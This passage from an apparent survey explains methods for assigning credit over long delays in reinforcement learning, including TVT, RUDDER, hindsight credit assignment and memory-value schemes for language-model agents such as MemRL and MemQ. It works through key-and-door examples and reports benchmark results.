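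Suppose the value at the door is 10 and the agent puts a weight of 0.5 on the key step. TVT adds 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5 to the reward at the key step, whereas with discounting alone the door would be worth only about 0.00000001 points there. Ordinary learning then passes the 4.5 points back over the preceding steps, so a step ten moves before the pickup, when the agent was walking toward the key, gains about 3 points.

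The other half of the weight sends another 4.5 points to other remembered steps. One read therefore sends back a total of 9 points, however sharp or blurred it is, as long as all the memories are old enough. A read at the threshold strength of 2 would give the key step only about 0.8 points and spread the rest over other steps. To discourage needless transfers, Hung and colleagues penalize the agent slightly for read strengths above the threshold.

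Learning starts when the agent happens to pick up the key in a few runs. At the door, it learns to search its memory of the first room because that helps it predict whether it will get the prize. Each strong search sends value back to the steps that led to the key, so the agent picks up the key more often, and later searches have more value to send back.

### Tests over one and two delays

Hung and colleagues compared TVT with three agents that lacked it: a plain LSTM, an LSTM with a searchable memory, and the full memory agent with reconstruction. Each learning curve averages five training runs.

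In the active version of the colour-matching task, the agent has five seconds to find a coloured square hidden in two connected rooms. After the apple phase, choosing the matching colour earns 10 points and choosing a wrong one earns 1, so guessing among the four colours averages 3.25. The full memory agent without TVT scored about 4.5, roughly what it would get if it saw the square by accident in one run out of five and guessed in the rest. The agent with TVT searched the rooms, turned to face the square and later chose the match. It learned this faster than the memory agents did when their apples were worth nothing. It also succeeded when the apple phase lasted 60 seconds instead of 30.

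In the key-and-door task, only the agent with TVT learned to pick up the key reliably. Its value estimate in the key room responded most to the pixels that showed the key. The agent learned just as easily when the key was blue and the door black, so retrieval did not depend on the two looking alike.

Over 20 runs, the return that TVT used for learning in the key room had nearly 100 times lower variance than the undiscounted return. This is because discounting shrinks the apple rewards' contribution to the return in the key room. Discounting would also shrink the door reward's contribution, but TVT transfers that value back to the key room.

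The five-phase task, in which the key opens a door that hides the coloured square, requires two transfers, each across a 15-second phase of collecting apples. When the agent recalls the square at the end, a memory read can send up to 0.9 × 10 = 9 points back to the moment it saw the square. The agent then learns to expect about 9 points at the door, so recalling the key there can send up to 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 points back to the first room. TVT solved the task reliably, while the other agents chose colours at chance level and didn't seek out the key. TVT's value estimates rose above the discounted reward that followed, first in the key room and again at the door.

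This chain links one remembered moment to another and skips the apples. But the key can gain credit only after the value at the door has risen, so each extra link adds a stage of learning.

Two further tests varied the kind of outcome. In one, the agent could touch three unfamiliar objects to learn which were good, then had to collect only the good ones after 30 seconds of collecting apples. The agent usually touched all three objects with TVT and about one without it. In the other test, every outcome was a loss, of 1 point with a red key, 10 with a blue key, and 20 with no key. The agent with TVT learned to take the red key.

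### The cost when no distant credit is due

A strong read can send value back even when the earlier step had nothing to do with the outcome. Hung and colleagues tested whether TVT hurt performance on three tasks that ordinary discounted learning handles well. It made no difference when the agent gathered mushrooms in open country, and it slightly lowered the final score when the agent had to find its way back to a goal. When the agent had to remember which way to look for each of a series of pictures, TVT slowed learning and lowered the final score, though the only agent that did better was the same one without TVT.

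The rule also doesn't limit the total credit. Each of the three queries can trigger its own transfer, and the program adds the transfers together. If all three queries focused entirely on the key, a door worth 10 points would add 27 points of credit to the key. An agent that had to choose between the key and an object worth 15 points would then wrongly choose the key. None of the published tasks offered such a choice.

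Training also took a lot of computation. Hung and colleagues ran 384 copies of the environment in parallel, and they note that TVT learns slowly, whereas people sometimes discover a distant cause quickly.

### Sending back gradients, rewards or learned associations

*Sparse Attentive Backtracking* (Ke, Goyal and colleagues, 2018) sends gradients along retrieved memories. Its example is a driver who hears a pop on the motorway, ignores it, and remembers it when she finds a flat tyre at the petrol station. The network is an LSTM that saves its state at fixed intervals and can retrieve only a few saved states at each step. During training, the gradient passes back only to the retrieved states and the few steps before each one.

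In one test, the network had to reproduce ten digits after a run of blank inputs. With 300 blanks, the best version of the sparse network got 99.9 per cent of the digits right, compared with 36 per cent for an LSTM trained through every step and 100 per cent for an LSTM that could attend to its whole past. The sparse network did better than both when Ke and colleagues trained all three with 100 blanks and tested them on longer delays. At 2,000 blanks, it got 47 per cent and the other two were at chance, 12.5 per cent. Sparse retrieval was important, since the network's score at 100 blanks fell to about 41 per cent when it could retrieve everything but still had short gradients.

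In these tasks, the network learns from a gradient computed by comparing its output with the right answer. In the key-and-door task, such a gradient would not make the agent more likely to pick up the key, so Hung and colleagues send value back instead.

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) moves reward to the steps that change the expected return. An LSTM predicts a run's total return at every step, and the change from one prediction to the next becomes the new reward for that step. Suppose the agent takes the key half the time and always opens the door when it has it. If the apples are worth 540 points on average, the prediction starts at 545 and rises to 550 when the agent picks up the key, so that step gets a reward of 5. If the agent leaves the room without the key, the prediction falls to 540 and that step gets −5. Random variation in the apple reward changes the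 prediction only when the agent collects the apples, so it doesn't affect the credit for the key.

A final correction makes the new rewards add up to the original total. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that this keeps the best policy the same, even if the predictions are poor. They point out that TVT lacks this guarantee, and the 27-point transfer shows why the guarantee matters.

With perfect predictions, no expected reward remains in the future, so an agent can learn an action's worth from its immediate reward alone. On three small tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER reached 90 per cent of the best possible return far sooner than the alternatives, and its advantage grew with the delay. Its final score was higher than a strong standard agent's in 29 of 52 Atari games and lower in the other 23. Its gains were largest in games with long delays, such as Bowling, where the score comes only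 at the end. The LSTM that makes the predictions handles very long runs poorly, so Arjona-Medina and colleagues cut the Atari runs into pieces of 500 frames. Wrong predictions also create false rewards.

Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, learn which states tend to come before reward. Their network explains each reward as

rₜ ≈ g(sₜ) Σ c(sₖ) + b(sₜ)

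The sum covers all earlier states in the run. The term *b* is the part of the reward explained by the current state, *c* is what each earlier state contributes, and the gate *g*, between 0 and 1, sets how much earlier states count now. For the door, the network could learn *g* = 1 at the door, *g* = 0 at the apples, and *c* = 10 for picking up the key. The agent then receives *c* as a bonus when it picks up the key, before it has seen the door.

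This removes a practical limit of TVT, which can send value only between moments in the same training segment. Raposo and colleagues add that TVT can't split a reward among several causes. They tested this with a game in which the agent tries to catch 20 falling balls and gets its score only at the end. Their agent learned to catch all 20, while the same agent without the learned bonus averaged 13, even with more than three times as much training. In a small grid version of the key-and-door task, with 60 steps of apples, the bonus spiked when the agent picked up the key and stayed near zero afterwards.

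Most agents had failed at the Atari game Skiing, which counts missed gates only at the end. The new agent reached human level in under 1.5 billion steps, compared with 43.5 billion for the previous best. Those figures come from the best training runs, and results varied widely between runs. The bonus did not hurt performance on Pong, which doesn't require assigning credit over long delays.

The network's design assumes that earlier states matter to only one later moment. If several states predict the same reward equally well, the network can credit any of them. Every step on which the agent visibly carries the key predicts the reward at the door as well as the pickup does, so the network could assign the bonus to steps in the apple rooms instead of to the pickup.

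### Recalling a memory does not show that it mattered

TVT credits whatever the agent recalls, and the agent recalls whatever helps it predict. Suppose a poster in the first room shows whether the door will give 10 points or none, with equal probability, and the agent can't affect which. The agent would learn to recall the poster at the door. TVT would then send back up to 9 points when the door gives 10 and nothing when it gives none, an average of up to 4.5, so the agent would learn to look at the poster even though looking doesn't increase its reward.

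RUDDER would handle this case correctly. Its prediction rises by 5 when the poster shows good news and falls by 5 when it shows bad news, so looking at the poster receives no credit on average. The learned associations of Raposo and colleagues might or might not handle it correctly, because their network does not determine how much of the reward is credited to the poster and how much to the door.

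TVT can also miss a real cause. If the screen showed the agent holding the key, the agent could predict the prize without searching its memory. It would have no reason to retrieve its memory of the key room, and TVT would send no value back to it.

The same doubt applies to systems that score their memories. *Spatial Memory Agent* (2026) describes an agent that rates each memory by the average reward that follows its retrieval, and warns that this average doesn't show whether the memory caused the reward. When the agent retrieves several memories together, you can't tell from the shared outcome what each one contributed.

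### Asking whether the action made a difference

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, compare two probabilities. One is the policy π, the chance that the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. The other is the hindsight probability *h*, the chance that it took *a*, given the state it later reached. An action's advantage over the agent's usual behaviour, leaving out its immediate reward and any discounting, is

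A(s, a) = E[Σ (h(a | s, sₖ) / π(a | s) − 1) Rₖ]

where *R*ₖ is the reward in the later state *s*ₖ. If the action had no bearing on reaching that state, the ratio is 1 and the reward drops out.

Suppose again that the agent takes the key half the time. It took the key in every run that ends with the prize, so the ratio is 1/0.5 = 2 and taking the key gets (2 − 1) × 10 = 10 points of credit. Leaving the key gets (0 − 1) × 10 = −10. Only half the runs end with the prize, so the average credits are +5 and −5. The agent collects apples equally well with or without the key, so their ratio is 1 and their variance of 1,890 no longer affects the credit.

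We can use the ratio to identify causes because the agent chooses partly at random. Among runs that pass through the same state, chance decides which action the agent takes, as in a randomized trial. A difference in what follows is due to the action, provided that the state includes everything that influenced the choice. If looking at the poster doesn't affect the reward, an agent that looks in half of all runs will also have looked in half of the rewarded runs, so looking gets no credit.

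Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the idea on three tiny problems, averaging 100 training runs for each. In one, the first choice determined the final reward, and the steps in between looked identical and gave random rewards. The method that used later states handled the noise best. Harutyunyan and colleagues call TVT biased and suggest using its memory search to choose which past states to examine, then applying the hindsight ratio to those states. They left open whether their method would work with large neural networks.

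### Where hindsight fails

The ratio works in the apple rooms only if the agent's state there doesn't reveal whether it has the key. If it does, every apple collected while holding the key looks like a result of taking the key. Each 5-point apple then adds (2 − 1) × 5 to the credit for the key, and the noise from the apples returns. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023) prove in *Would I have gotten that reward?* that in the extreme case, where every sequence of actions leads to its own distinct state, the hindsight method reduces to the ordinary policy update, with all its variance. Detailed images come close to this case because almost every action changes some pixels.

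Their own method, Counterfactual Contribution Analysis (COCOA), assigns credit based on whether the agent would still have got the reward if it had acted differently. It uses the same ratio but conditions on the reward instead of the state. An apple's 5 points don't show whether the agent picked up the key, so they get no weight, while the door's 10 points show that it did. In a one-dimensional key-and-door task, COCOA kept performing well as the distance grew, while the state-based method and the other baselines got worse.

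The size of a reward can also give too little information about earlier actions. If the door gave 5 points, like an apple, the model would have to learn that a 5-point reward raises the probability that the agent took the key from 50 to 50.2 per cent. For such cases, Meulemans and colleagues condition the model on a learned description of the object that gave the reward.

Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, found that even with a perfect hindsight model, COCOA credits an action with its immediate reward whether or not the action caused it. They tested this on a 50-step task in which only the first choice matters. That choice determines whether the final reward is +0.02 or −0.02, while each earlier step gives a reward of 0.12 or −0.08 at random. The sum of the random rewards in a run has a standard deviation of about 0.7, some 35 times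 the size of the final reward. COCOA learned much more slowly than their corrected version, which applies the ratio to immediate rewards too. In a one-step test with two actions, the correction cut the variance of the update from 5.99 to 0.11. The key-and-door task does not reveal this flaw because the key room has no random rewards.

In practice the agent has to learn the hindsight probabilities, and *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists learning them from limited data as an open question. The probabilities change whenever the policy does, so the agent usually has to learn them from its latest runs. A common remedy is to start from the policy's own probabilities and learn only a correction. Ramesh and colleagues' version still beat COCOA with a learned model when the delay was long and the rewards in between were noisy. They find that standard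 methods remain the better choice when useful feedback follows soon after an action.

Hindsight doesn't help an agent find the key in the first place, either. If the agent takes the key in one run out of 100, the ratio in a run with the prize is 100, and the update is 990 points. The updates average out to the correct 9.9, but the agent gets no update in most runs and a huge one in the rest.

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) removes outside luck in another way, by comparing each return with a baseline that uses information about what happened later. Suppose the apples bring 600 points in a run with the key, 60 more than usual, and the total return is 610. An ordinary baseline of 545 would credit the agent with 65. A baseline that accounts for the good apples would be 605, which leaves a credit of 5. The baseline must not use anything that reveals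 the action, or it would also subtract the action's effect.

The table compares the methods on the key-and-door example, for an agent that takes the key half the time and always opens the door when it has the key. The comparison assumes perfect predictions and ignores ordinary discounting.

| Method | What travels back | Credit at the key step |
|---|---|---|
| TVT | The value estimated at the moment of recall | 4.5 at a read weight of 0.5 |
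| Sparse Attentive Backtracking | Gradients to stored network states | None for the choice to take the key |
| RUDDER | Changes in the predicted return | 5 |
| Synthetic Returns | A learned contribution to later reward | 10, if no other state shares it |
| Hindsight credit and COCOA | Reward, weighted by how much the action changed its probability | 5 on average |

### Crediting information, and crediting events

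An agent that looks for the coloured square gains only information. Strauss, Sotirakis and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity*, propose crediting the act of looking with the value of that information, which is how much better the agent can do with it than without it. In the colour-matching task, this would be 10 − 3.25 = 6.75 points, whereas TVT can send back up to 9. They prove that this measure is a lower bound on the best value of the action that obtained the information. The same quantity would decide which memories are worth retrieving. The measure would give the memory of the key no credit, because the best action at the door is to walk forward whatever the agent remembers. They have so far tested only the retrieval part of the algorithm, in a pilot.

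Other work from 2026 applies these ideas to language-model agents. *Learning What to Remember* (2026) credits each rewrite of an agent's memory only for what it adds to the previous version. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) uses retrieved "bookmarks" to weight credit, but does this separately from the usual comparison of whole runs.

All the agents tested so far link time steps, and none learns event boundaries. TVT's threshold groups moments of strong recall, but not the experiences the agent recalls. Sparse Attentive Backtracking saves its states at fixed intervals. Ke and colleagues suggest saving unusual or unexpected moments instead, as people tend to do, which would be closer to event segmentation.

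The tasks had clear event boundaries, but the agents had no way to use them. In Hung and colleagues' tasks, the agent moves abruptly from one room to the next, and the walls and floor usually change colour. In the key-and-door example, an agent that stored one record per event would search five records instead of 520, but any credit for the key event would cover all 20 steps of that event.

*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) does pass reward from event to event. It moves reward backward through a graph that connects each event to the earlier events that explain it, without changing the total. It stops when it reaches a maximum depth, when an event has no suitable predecessor, or when too little reward remains to pass on. With a correct graph, the door's points would go to the key and skip the apples, but a wrong link would send them to the wrong event even though the total stays the same.

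Nobody appears to have tested whether event boundaries improve value transport. An experimenter could keep TVT unchanged and vary only when the agent stores a record: at every step, at each sharp change in what it sees, or at the same number of random moments. If the agent needed less training to learn to fetch the key with records at the changes than with records at random moments, the position of the boundaries would be helping it assign credit, beyond any benefit from a smaller memory.

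## Language-model agents with stored experiences

The simplest way for a language-model agent to keep its experience is to leave it all in its context, the text the model reads before producing its next output. But contexts fill up quickly. *From Reasoning to Agentic* mentions a software-engineering set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per task.

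Other agents keep notes. MemAgent, one of the systems that *Uni-Mem* describes, reads a long input in chunks and rewrites a single note of limited length after each chunk. Mem0 keeps a searchable store. A language model picks out facts from each conversation, compares them with similar facts in the store, and adds, updates or deletes entries. When asked a question, Mem0 fetches the entries that best match it.

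Suppose an agent does office work for several clients. On Monday it discovers that one client's sales file stores dates as text, which breaks its calculations, and it writes a note about this. On Wednesday the program retrieves the note while the agent is cleaning a second file, and the agent follows it. A store like Mem0's doesn't track whether following the note helped. To learn the note's worth, the program has to use the outcome to change how likely the note is to come up next time, for example by adjusting a number attached to it.

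Without that step, retrieval can hurt performance. *MemQ* (Liao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that retrieved past attempts by similarity alone. They did much better than agents with no memory at automating office workflows (41 against 30 per cent of new tasks solved), but slightly worse at calling software functions (55 against 57 per cent) and at data science (41 against 44 per cent).

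### Where these systems place event boundaries

A program that stores experience also has to divide it into records. Many programs do this by the clock or the format of the input, but some use the content. *Worth Remembering* (Gorlo, Wise and colleagues, 2026) describes EM-LLM, which measures how improbable each token is under the language model and uses a threshold on that measure to divide the context into events of varying length. This resembles event segmentation theory, in which a new event begins when predictions fail. MemoryOS, another system in the *Uni-Mem* comparison, groups dialogue by topic.

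Gorlo and colleagues applied the idea to a robot's camera. A network trained on video turns the latest 64 frames into 1,024 numbers. The program compares each number *z* with its recent mean μ and standard deviation σ, and averages the results:

surprise = average of |z − μ| / σ

If the numbers vary randomly around steady means, the surprise stays near 0.8. When someone opens a door in front of the robot, many numbers move away from their means at once and the surprise rises. The program stores eight frames around each peak that exceeds the median surprise by about one standard deviation. It stored 1.28 of these records a minute, which together contained 1.7 per cent of all frames.

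The researchers then asked questions about seven long recordings, such as what colour hat was worn by someone who had opened a door. They gave the comparison systems the same number of records, taken at regular or random moments.

| When the robot stored a record | Questions answered correctly | Average error in location | Average error in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (map of the surroundings only) | 71.1% | 41.8 m | 1.8 min |
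| At regular intervals | 76.1% | 40.3 m | 1.9 min |
| At random moments | 76.1% | 41.3 m | 2.0 min |
| At peaks of surprise | 79.6% | 36.6 m | 1.5 min |

Each method stored the same number of records, so the advantage over regular and random storage must come from when the records were stored. Researchers have yet to run this kind of comparison on TVT. The robot only had to answer questions, so the result shows that well-timed records help memory but doesn't test credit assignment. The robot also stores the moment of change rather than the whole event between two changes.

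None of these systems passes reward back. The robot's surprise signal contains no reward, and EM-LLM's signal measures only how well the model predicted the text. D-Mem, which Gorlo and colleagues mention briefly, comes closer. It uses a reward prediction error to decide whether to store a piece of language, but not to revise the value of earlier events.

### MemRL: only the retrieved memories learn

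Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, attach a learned value to each memory and leave the language model itself unchanged. A memory has three parts: the request that started a task, a summary of what the agent did, and a number called its utility. For each new task the program goes through five steps:

1. It finds the memories whose requests are similar enough to the new one.
2. It ranks them by a mixture of similarity and utility.
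3. It places the best few in the model's context, and the agent attempts the task.
4. It updates the utility of each memory that it placed there.
5. A language model summarises the attempt as a new memory with a starting utility.

The update is

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

where *Q* is the utility, *r* is the outcome and α is the learning rate. If α is 0.1, a memory with a utility of 0.6 rises to 0.64 after a success (*r* = 1) and falls to 0.54 after a failure (*r* = 0). The utility therefore tracks how often tasks succeed when the agent has this memory in front of it.

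Suppose the office agent used Monday's note on dates to clean the second file on Wednesday, then wrote a note on cleaning files. On Friday it retrieves the cleaning note and successfully produces a report. MemRL raises the utility of the cleaning note but not of the note on dates, although the agent might never have written the cleaning note without the note on dates.

Zhang and colleagues compared MemRL with several other memory systems, using language models that newer ones have since surpassed. Over ten passes through the same tasks, agents with MemRL solved 79.8 per cent of them at least once, averaged over five sets of tasks. The best of the other systems, MemP, which also turns past attempts into written procedures but doesn't learn their values, solved 76.0 per cent. An agent with no memory that tried each task ten times solved 74.3 per cent, so repeated attempts account for much of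 the total. The results on new tasks, with the memory store frozen, are better evidence. MemRL solved 79.4 per cent of these, MemP 76.6 per cent and an agent with no memory 70.9 per cent.

On a set of very hard, largely unrelated exam questions, MemRL solved 60.6 per cent at least once. A version that used only feedback from earlier attempts at the same question solved 61.0 per cent. Values assigned to memories of other tasks can help only if the tasks are related.

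Agents succeeded 21.5 per cent of the time when they used memories with the lowest utilities and 88.1 per cent with the highest. This is weak evidence that the high-utility memories caused the successes, because a memory that is mostly retrieved for easy tasks also gets a high utility.

*Spatial Memory Agent* uses a similar rule for questions about images and also updates only the memories it retrieves. With four different models, it beat the strongest alternative by 1.7 to 2.9 points on average. On one benchmark, however, it scored 5.5 points lower when the model that wrote the notes was given only whether the answer was right, not the right answer itself. A note's content may therefore matter at least as much as how the program scores it.

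### MemQ: credit along a graph of memories

MemQ, which Liao and colleagues built on the same kind of store, passes credit to the older memories too. When the agent finishes a task and writes a new memory, MemQ records the memories the agent retrieved for that task as the new memory's parents. These records form a provenance graph, which shows how each memory descends from earlier ones. Links always run from older to newer memories, so the graph has no cycles.

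After each task, MemQ computes a TD error for every memory *m* that the agent retrieved:

δ = R + γQ(new) − Q(m)

Here *R* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and *Q*(new) is the value of the memory the agent has just written. That value starts as the average of its parents' values. The TD error rewards a memory both for the outcome of the task and for helping to produce a memory that may be useful later.

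MemQ then works backward through the graph. An ancestor *d* links away from a retrieved memory changes by

α(γλ)ᵈδ

This is the formula for an eligibility trace, with links between memories in place of time steps. A link counts the same whether the agent wrote the two memories a minute or a month apart.

Suppose the office agent now has to make a sales forecast. It retrieves its note on the report, which has a value of 0.6, and a note about chart colours, which has a value of 0.4. The forecast succeeds and the agent writes a new note, whose value starts at 0.5, the average of the two. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9, the trace decay λ be 0.7 and the learning rate α be 0.1. The TD error for the report note is

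δ = 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.85

| Memory | Links from the retrieved memory | Weight | Change in value under MemQ | Change under MemRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note on the report | 0 | 1 | +0.085 | +0.040 |
| Note on cleaning files (parent) | 1 | 0.63 | +0.054 | None |
| Note on dates (grandparent) | 2 | 0.40 | +0.034 | None |

So Monday's discovery gains value from a forecast made days later, even though the agent made that forecast without looking at the note on dates. TVT could not have done this in one transfer, because it sends value only to moments the agent recalls.

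Each task is one event here, and its end is the event boundary. Each task is also a training episode, but it makes sense to pass credit across its end because the store carries over, so work on one task changes what the agent can do in the next. MemQ discounts once per link, which amounts to discounting at event boundaries. The agent can't raise its values by drawing fewer boundaries, because whoever supplies the tasks sets them.

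A language model condenses each attempt into a script of three to five steps, and MemQ gives the whole script a single value, so it doesn't assign credit within an event. In the key-and-door game, a whole run would become one script. That script might well advise picking up the key, but the advice would come from the language model's knowledge of keys and doors, not from MemQ's values.

### What the values converge to

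Liao and colleagues prove that each memory's value converges if the graph stops growing and the agent keeps learning from the same records. The final value is an average over the tasks for which the agent retrieved the memory. Each task contributes its outcome plus γ times the value of the memory written after it. λ changes how quickly value moves but doesn't affect the final value.

The proof also leaves out MemQ's limit on the size of each change. In practice the graph keeps growing, and an old memory may never be retrieved again. Credit can then reach it only through the trace, so speed matters more than the proof implies.

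The rule favours old memories. Suppose that γ is 0.5, that every task succeeds, and that the agent retrieved each note in a chain exactly once, to write the next. If the newest note has a value of 0.5, its parent has a final value of 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, its grandparent 1.63 and its great-grandparent 1.81. The older notes rank higher even though every task succeeded. This is partly by design, since an early note may have contributed to more successes. But the newest note may already contain everything useful in the older ones, in which case retrieving them again would add nothing.

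The starting value of a new memory can also raise another memory's value after a failure. If the forecast had failed, the TD error for the note on chart colours would have been 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.4 = +0.05, because the new note had inherited part of its value from the better note on the report. With a discount factor of 0.5, the error would have been −0.15, so this happens mainly when the discount factor is high.

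Actual updates are also smaller than the table shows when a memory receives credit by several routes, because MemQ averages all of a memory's contributions from one pass through the tasks. A memory that received 0.085 for being retrieved and 0.034 as a grandparent would change by about 0.059, less than it would from the direct credit alone.

### How much the distant credit adds

Liao and colleagues tested MemQ on five sets of practical tasks. The table gives the percentage of new tasks solved with no further learning, averaged over repeated runs. The last column gives the γλ they used, which is the share of the credit that remains after each link.

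| Tasks | New tasks | No memory | MemRL | Best rival | MemQ | Credit kept per link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system commands | 150 | 66.9 | 74.4 | 74.4 (MemRL) | 74.7 | 0.35 |
| Programming problems | 35 | 44.8 | 45.7 | 50.5 (similarity search) | 51.4 | 0.29 |
| Function calls | 100 | 56.7 | 60.1 | 61.4 (MemP) | 62.4 | 0.40 |
| Data science | 116 | 44.0 | 42.5 | 45.4 (Mem0) | 47.7 | 0.45 |
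| Workflow automation | 120 | 30.3 | 43.2 | 43.2 (MemRL) | 44.7 | 0.40 |

MemQ averaged 56.2 per cent, 2.53 points more than MemP, which had the next-best average. MemQ came first on all five benchmarks, but a method other than MemP came second on most of them, and MemQ's lead over the runner-up averaged only about 1.2 points. Its 0.95-point lead on the programming problems amounts to one more problem solved across three runs of 35 problems. The approximate 95 per cent confidence intervals for MemQ's and MemP's averages overlap slightly.

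MemQ beat MemRL by 3.0 points on average. This is the more relevant comparison, because MemRL is similar to MemQ but lacks the graph. However, the two also gave new memories different starting values on data science and workflow automation. MemRL started them at zero, while MemQ started them at their parents' average or, if they had no parents, at 0.66. In a separate test on the programming problems, starting MemQ's memories at zero cut its score from 51.4 to 34.3 per cent. Part of MemQ's advantage on data science and workflow automation could therefore come from the starting values.

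MemQ's ablations give better evidence about distant credit. Setting λ to zero stops credit at the retrieved memories, but the TD error still includes the value of the new memory. Setting γ to zero also removes that term, which leaves essentially MemRL's rule.

| Tasks | Points lost on new tasks with λ = 0 | Points lost on new tasks with γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| Function calls | 4.4 | 2.4 |
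| Data science | 4.9 | 3.7 |

Stopping credit at the first link hurt on all three sets, as expected if distant credit helps. The losses on programming look larger than they are, since 8.6 points is only three problems out of 35. Puzzlingly, setting γ to zero did less damage than setting λ to zero on every set, even though it removes everything that setting λ to zero removes and more. Using the new memory's value may therefore hurt unless credit also travels further, which would make sense if that memory's starting value, a plain average of its parents' values, is uninformative.

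Passing credit too far back can also hurt performance. On the data-science tasks, with γ at 0.9, agents solved 70.3 per cent of the training tasks on the last pass when λ was 0.5, compared with 65.8 per cent when it was 0 and 65.0 per cent when it was 0.9. In the main experiments, each link passes on between 29 and 45 per cent of the credit, so a grandparent receives 8 to 20 per cent, and MemQ stops after four links. The benefit, if real, comes mostly from parents and grandparents. None of the experiments shows a benefit from passing value back through a long chain of events.

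MemQ beat the best rival by 0.19, 0.83 and 0.84 points on three sets of multiple-choice questions, or one or two more correct answers over three runs. On one set, made up of difficult science questions, it answered 98.5 per cent of the training questions correctly by the last pass but only 61.7 per cent of new ones. Liao and colleagues suggest that such questions are largely self-contained, so a procedure learned from one helps little with the next.

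### A link records exposure, not cause

A link in the provenance graph shows that one memory was in the agent's context when it wrote another, but not that the agent used the earlier memory. In the forecast example, even if the agent ignored the note on chart colours, that note has a TD error of 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 1.05 and gains 0.105, more than the note on the report. Every ancestor of the note on chart colours gains value as well. TVT has the same problem when an agent recalls an irrelevant poster, except that here the mistake spreads along the links.

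Liao and colleagues treat the value of a set of memories as the average of their individual values plus a remainder, which accounts for memories that help, duplicate or distract from one another. MemQ learns only the individual values. Zhang and colleagues likewise list unclear credit among several memories as a limitation of MemRL. They suggest using Shapley values, a game-theory method that divides a joint result according to what each member adds to every possible group.

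More data may not be enough to assign credit to individual memories. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) proves that if an agent always retrieves the same number of memories, the outcomes don't determine the credit of any of them. Suppose each outcome is a baseline plus a contribution from each of three retrieved memories. Adding 0.1 to every memory's contribution and subtracting 0.3 from the baseline gives the same predictions. These outcomes are therefore consistent with the memories either helping or harming the agent, compared with having none.

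The remedy is to vary which memories the agent retrieves and how many. MemQ does this only a little. It chose memories at random 10 per cent of the time on data science and workflow automation, and never on the programming problems. It also set no minimum similarity on data science and workflow automation, so once the store had filled up, the agent would nearly always have retrieved the full number of memories.

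A program can also estimate what would have happened without a particular memory. *MEMOIR* (2026) compares this counterfactual score with a simple measure of word overlap on 1,905 questions about long conversations. The counterfactual score correlated slightly better with whether the search had found the right evidence (0.49 against 0.45), but took ten times as long to compute. A search can also find the right evidence without improving the outcome.

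### Crediting events in a long conversation

MemRL and MemQ leave the language model unchanged and learn numerical values for its memories. Other researchers train the model that writes and edits the memories. They mostly start from group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same task several times and training makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely.

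Yan, Bahloul and colleagues (2026) point out in *Memory-R2* that this comparison becomes unfair when the agent has a memory. Suppose that in the fourth session of a long conversation, one attempt deletes a friend's name and another keeps it. By the tenth session the two attempts are working with different memory stores, so an excellent edit may look bad because of the earlier deletion.

One solution is to rerun part of the conversation. The program picks some sessions at random. For each one, it restores one attempt's store to its state just before the session and has the model process that session several times. All the reruns start from the same store, so differences between their scores come from that session. As soon as the session ends, the program scores each rerun on questions whose answers lie in the session. It also still compares whole conversations, which can detect when a later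 session spoils a good note.

On LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, the reruns raised the average word overlap with the correct answers from 46.6 to 49.7 per cent, and the share of required evidence missing from the store fell from 10.2 to 6.7 per cent. This gain was modest, and training on short conversations before long ones mattered far more. Without that training order, the overlap fell to 24.1 per cent.

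*Uni-Mem* assigns credit to smaller units. An event is the arrival of either a question or a chunk of dialogue with at most two new messages. The model may search the store during both kinds of event, but it may create, update or delete notes only during a dialogue event. All the model's operations within an event share the same credit.

The method finds the responsible event using labels in the training data that mark which chunks contain the answer to each question. The training program gives the notes from those chunks directly to a separate model that doesn't change during training, and checks whether that model can answer. If it can, the events that produced the notes get credit, whether or not the agent's own search would have found the notes. The program penalises a failed search only if the store held enough to answer the question.

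For example, suppose two questions depend on chunk 40, and in four attempts at the conversation the notes from that chunk support two, one, one and no correct answers. The average is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.71. Training gives the first attempt's operations at chunk 40 a weight of (2 − 1)/0.71 ≈ 1.4, which makes them more likely, and the last attempt's a weight of about −1.4, which makes them less likely. The method also scores successive edits to a note together. If event 5 creates a note, event 12 updates it and event 20 deletes it, all three share the score of whatever evidence remains.

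These boundaries don't depend on the content of the conversation, but they let the program compare attempts event by event. Every attempt receives the same messages in the same order, so event 40 in one attempt corresponds to event 40 in every other. If the agent drew its own boundaries, they would differ between attempts and the events would no longer match.

Adding event-wise credit to standard GRPO raised accuracy on LoCoMo from 77.0 to 78.2 per cent for a model without preparatory training, and from 84.0 to 87.1 per cent for one first trained on examples of good memory management. The full method reached 88.8 per cent. A larger model without any of this training scored 87.1 per cent in the same set-up, so the tools account for much of the performance.

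The paper also compares its method with Memory-R2, which scored 77.9 per cent in the researchers' own test, although Yan and colleagues had reported 87.1 per cent. The difference comes from the instructions given to the language model that marks the answers. Changing those instructions moved the score by about 9 points, three times as much as event-wise credit did, so scores from different papers can't be used to rank these methods.

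| Method | One event | What learns from the outcome | How the method finds the responsible event |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemRL | One task | Values of the retrieved memories | It credits whatever the agent retrieved |
| MemQ | One task | Values of those memories and their ancestors | It follows recorded retrievals |
| Memory-R2 | One session of a conversation | The model that writes and edits notes | Labels, plus reruns from the same store |
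| Uni-Mem | Up to two messages, or one question | The model that writes, edits and searches notes | Labels, plus the history of edits |

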